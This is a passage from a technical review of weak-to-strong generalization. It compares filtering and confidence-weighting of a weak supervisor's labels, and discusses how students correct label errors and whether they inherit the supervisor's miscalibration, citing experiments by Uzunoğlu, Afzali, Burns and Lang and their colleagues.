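For the Qwen students, the random mathematics baseline also benefited from trusted answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues grouped the problems by difficulty and sampled from each group according to the supervisor's accuracy there, which they could calculate only with those answers. They added the Gemma and Llama experiment because Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are spurious. Llama scored 45.8% before training. Random selection, log-probability and verbalized confidence all left it slightly below that score, while the learned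 predictor raised it to 51.1%.

The predictor needs many trusted answers to work this well. In a separate chess test, its AUROC was 0.76 after training on 100 puzzles, 0.84 after 1,000 and 0.96 after 50,000. It also didn't transfer between kinds of task. After training on chess, its AUROC on multiple-choice questions was only 0.56.

### Weighting preference labels by confidence

Instead of discarding doubtful labels, a developer can give them less weight. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested this on preference labels. They trained a supervisor with 125 million or 500 million parameters on 30% of a set of human preferences, had it label the rest, and used those labels to train a larger model, mainly with direct preference optimization. If the supervisor gives the preferred response a score of $s^+$ and the other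 a score of $s^-$, the pair's weight in the loss is

$$C = 2\left(\sigma(s^+ - s^-) - 0.5\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Since $\sigma(s^+ - s^-)$ is the supervisor's confidence $p$, the weight is $2p-1$, the probability margin from the section on other scores. A label at 0.50 has no weight, one at 0.692 has a weight of 0.38, and one at 0.988 has a weight of 0.98.

This is a sensible choice if $p$ is calibrated. A label then pushes the student in the right direction with probability $p$ and in the wrong one with probability $1-p$, for a net push of $2p-1$. The rule for valuing noisy labels extends to weights $w_i$ on labels with accuracy $a_i$:

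$$\text{equivalent correct labels} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i(2a_i-1)\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Weighting the overconfident supervisor's 10,000 labels gives about 2,350, compared with 2,160 for the best filter in the table above. Recalibrating first would raise the weighted figure only to 2,400, so weighting works nearly as well with some overconfidence.

Afzali and colleagues compared filtering and weighting on three sets of questions about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their main measure is how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's response above the response of the same model before preference training. The averages, in per cent, were:

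| Training labels | OPT-125M → OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-0.5B → Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| All weak labels | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| Most confident 50% | 67.8 | 64.0 |
| Most confident 30% | 70.0 | 66.9 |
| All weak labels, weighted | 71.8 | 72.7 |

On every dataset, keeping only the most confident 30% of the weak labels did better than using all of them, by 1.8 to 8.1 points. Weighting the labels by confidence did better still, and it doesn't require choosing a cut-off. How the weight was calculated from confidence also mattered. In the Qwen experiment, using $p$ itself as the weight, which never falls below 0.5, lowered the average from 72.7 to 69.4.

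These differences are less certain than they look. Afzali and colleagues trained each model once, and the variation they report comes from splitting the test set. They also give different scores in two comparisons for what appears to be the same human-label baseline on the combined dataset. The OPT student scores 64.4 in one and 71.5 in the other, and the Qwen student scores 61.8 and 71.1. These gaps are larger than the average advantage of weighting over the 30% filter, which was 1.8 points for OPT and 5.8 for Qwen.

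A reward model is also an imperfect judge, because it may share the supervisor's biases. If both prefer longer responses, a student trained on the supervisor's most confident labels may score well just by writing more. Afzali and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge, and it generally favoured the weighted method over human labels and an earlier weak-supervision method. But they didn't use GPT-4 to compare weighting with filtering. The earlier method also used a less accurate supervisor (about 55%, compared with 65%), so some of the improvement over it may come from better labels.

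The researchers call $C$ "well-calibrated" after showing that it lies between 0 and 1, but a score can stay in that range without being calibrated. They report no calibration error, and $C$ isn't meant to equal the probability that a label is right. If $p$ is calibrated and equals 0.75, the label has a 75% chance of being right, but $C$ is 0.50.

Weighting also stopped helping when the student generated new responses during training and the supervisor had to judge them. On the combined dataset, the weighted method scored 55.1, the earlier unweighted method 56.3, and training with a dedicated reward model 85.3. Afzali and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, since the supervisor had trained on a fixed set of older responses.

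### Why purer labels may not produce a better student

Even when filtering leaves enough data, it tends to keep easy examples, which may not teach the student to solve hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on correct labels for easy chess puzzles only. Fine-tuning improved the models' performance on the average puzzle but not on hard ones. Filters that keep only questions on which repeated samples agree can also lose hard questions.

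Uzunoğlu and colleagues separated the effects of difficulty and purity in chess, where every puzzle has a difficulty rating. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of Qwen3 students trained on 50,000 puzzles each:

| Training data | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weak labels | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random weak labels, difficulty matched to the filter | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
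| Weak labels kept by the learned predictor | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| The same puzzles with trusted answers | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Trusted answers without filtering | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

Training on easier puzzles helped the two smaller students and hurt the two larger ones, even though the labels were about as accurate as those in the random selection. Developers training a very capable student therefore have more reason to worry about losing hard examples.

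About 4.7% of the labels kept by the predictor disagreed with the trusted answers, but replacing them slightly lowered the students' accuracy. Many of these supposed errors were better moves than the dataset's answers, according to the chess engine Stockfish. The 14-billion-parameter student reached 43.6% accuracy when trained on trusted answers to the selected puzzles, compared with 39.9% for trusted answers to unfiltered puzzles. Neither set had any labels that the dataset counts as wrong, so the choice of puzzles, rather than label errors, explains the difference.

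#### Errors that the student corrects

Some wrong labels do little harm because the student overrides them. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) call this *pseudolabel correction* in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and explain it by how the student treats similar examples. Suppose a supervisor labels 100 film reviews that the student represents in nearly the same way, and 80 of the labels are right. The student can't easily learn the 20 wrong answers without also getting some of the other 80 wrong, so it is likely to answer all 100 correctly. Removing the 20 wrong labels would raise purity from 0.80 to 1 but might not change the student at all.

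The student fails to correct the supervisor's errors when they form a pattern it can learn, such as labelling sarcastic reviews by their literal meaning. The student can copy that rule without making other mistakes. A confidence filter keeps such errors if the supervisor is confident about them, so it should help most when the errors are systematic but the supervisor is unsure.

EleutherAI tried to remove label errors by fitting simple classifiers to the strong student's activations before fine-tuning, then generally dropping the 10% of weak labels that disagreed most with these classifiers. The students did worse than with ordinary training, possibly because a strong model would already override many of the labels that conflict with its activations.

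#### Examples that the filter removes

The student can also learn to label the kinds of examples that filtering removed. Suppose a supervisor is confident about reviews that contain "excellent" or "terrible" but unsure about those that contain "sublime" or "dire". The strong student may already represent "dire" much like "terrible", in which case training on the confident labels also teaches it to classify the discarded reviews. Lang and colleagues call this *coverage expansion*.

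Coverage expansion requires that the discarded examples resemble kept ones with correct labels. In the film-review example they do, so a strict filter does little harm. Difficult mathematics problems may need steps that never occur in easy ones, which would leave the student nothing to generalize from. The effect of a given coverage therefore depends on the task.

### Whether the student inherits miscalibration

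A student trained on soft labels can also copy the supervisor's overconfidence, and the bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* link the two models' calibration errors. A simple inequality shows why such a link exists. Let $f_w(x)$ and $f_s(x)$ be the supervisor's and student's probabilities of "yes", and let $d$ be the distance from calibration, the smallest average change that would make the probabilities calibrated. Then

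$$\left|d(f_s) - d(f_w)\right| \le \mathbb{E}\left|f_s(x) - f_w(x)\right|.$$

This holds because we can calibrate the student by first changing its probabilities to the supervisor's and then calibrating those. The total change is at most the average difference between the models plus $d(f_w)$, and the same argument applies with the two models swapped.

If the supervisor's distance from calibration is 0.09 and the student's probabilities differ from the supervisor's soft labels by 0.02 on average, the student's distance must be between 0.07 and 0.11. If they differ by 0.20, the student's distance could be from 0 to 0.29. A student that closely fits the soft labels will therefore be about as miscalibrated as the supervisor, while one that departs from them may be better or worse calibrated. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also warns that fitting the weak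 labels too closely can make the student less accurate on new data.

Hard labels can make the student more overconfident than its supervisor. If the student learns to predict the overconfident supervisor's hard labels almost perfectly, cross-entropy pushes its confidence close to 1. Only 70% of those labels are right, so the student's confidence is about 0.30 too high, compared with 0.093 if it copied the soft labels. Training on only the most confident 40% of labels reduces the gap to about 0.15 on similar examples. But the student is then not trained on examples where the supervisor was less confident, so its confidence on those could be far too high.

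A developer who needs calibrated probabilities from the student should recalibrate it using trusted answers, because fitting a temperature to weak labels would match the student's confidence to how often it agrees with the supervisor rather than how often it is right.

### Explaining the mixed results

The experiments compared filtering with different alternatives:

| Experiment | Supervisor's accuracy | Filtered labels | Alternative | Effect of filtering by model probability |
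|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | about 60% | top 5–20% per class | ordinary training | helped |
| Burns and colleagues | 70–80% or more | top 5–20% per class | ordinary training | no benefit |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, multiple choice | 43–53% | fixed number | same number at random | −0.3 to +0.4 points |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, chess | 7–29% | fixed number | same number at random | −0.6 to +9.9 points |
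| Afzali and colleagues, preferences | 63–69% | top 30% | all weak labels | +1.8 to +8.1 points |

Supervisor accuracy alone can't explain the pattern. An accuracy of 60% is close to guessing on yes-or-no questions but far above guessing when choosing a chess move. The reported accuracy may also differ from the accuracy of the labels being filtered. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report 6.9% for the Qwen chess supervisor, but their learned predictor had a Brier score of 0.113 and an ECE of only 0.022 on that supervisor's labels. If 6.9% of those labels were right, always predicting 0.069 would give a lower Brier score of 0.064, so the labels in that test were probably more accurate than 6.9%.

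A filter's benefit also depends on how much room there is for improvement. For the Qwen3-14B student on multiple-choice questions, random weak labels were only one point worse than trusted answers, so no filter was likely to help much. For the OLMo2-13B student, the gap was 6.5 points, but log-probability filtering gained only 0.4. Log-probability probably ranked those labels poorly, since filtering by other scores selected much better examples for the same student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues didn't report the AUROC or purity of log-probability filtering, so this explanation is untested.

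The amount of data left after filtering matters most when the student starts with little skill at the task. In chess, the Qwen3-1.7B student reached 3.4% accuracy with 5,000 labels chosen by the learned predictor and 17.1% with 10,000. With 5,000 trusted answers, it reached only 1.7%. A filter that cut 50,000 labels to 5,000 would therefore have left this student with very low accuracy even if every remaining label were correct. Afzali and colleagues kept about 15,000 pairs when they filtered their combined dataset to 30%, and their students had already learned to write responses, so losing data probably hurt them less.

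Preference labels may also benefit more from filtering than factual ones, because people may disagree on the low-confidence pairs that a filter removes. This could explain why training on a small supervisor's most confident labels worked better than training on human labels for all the pairs. But filtering also shortens training, and too much preference training can make a model worse. Afzali and colleagues didn't train a student on a random 30% of the pairs, so part of their gain from filtering could have come from training on less data.

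Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared filtered labels with random samples of the same size, but they didn't train students on all the weak labels. Their results therefore show whether selecting by score yields better examples than selecting at random, but can't show whether discarding the other labels was worthwhile. A complete test would compare three students, one trained on all the weak labels, one on the filtered labels and one on a random sample of the same size as the filtered set. For fine-tuned yes-or-no classifiers, it should also include filters that keep 40% to 80% of the labels, because Burns and colleagues reported results only for keeping 20% or fewer.
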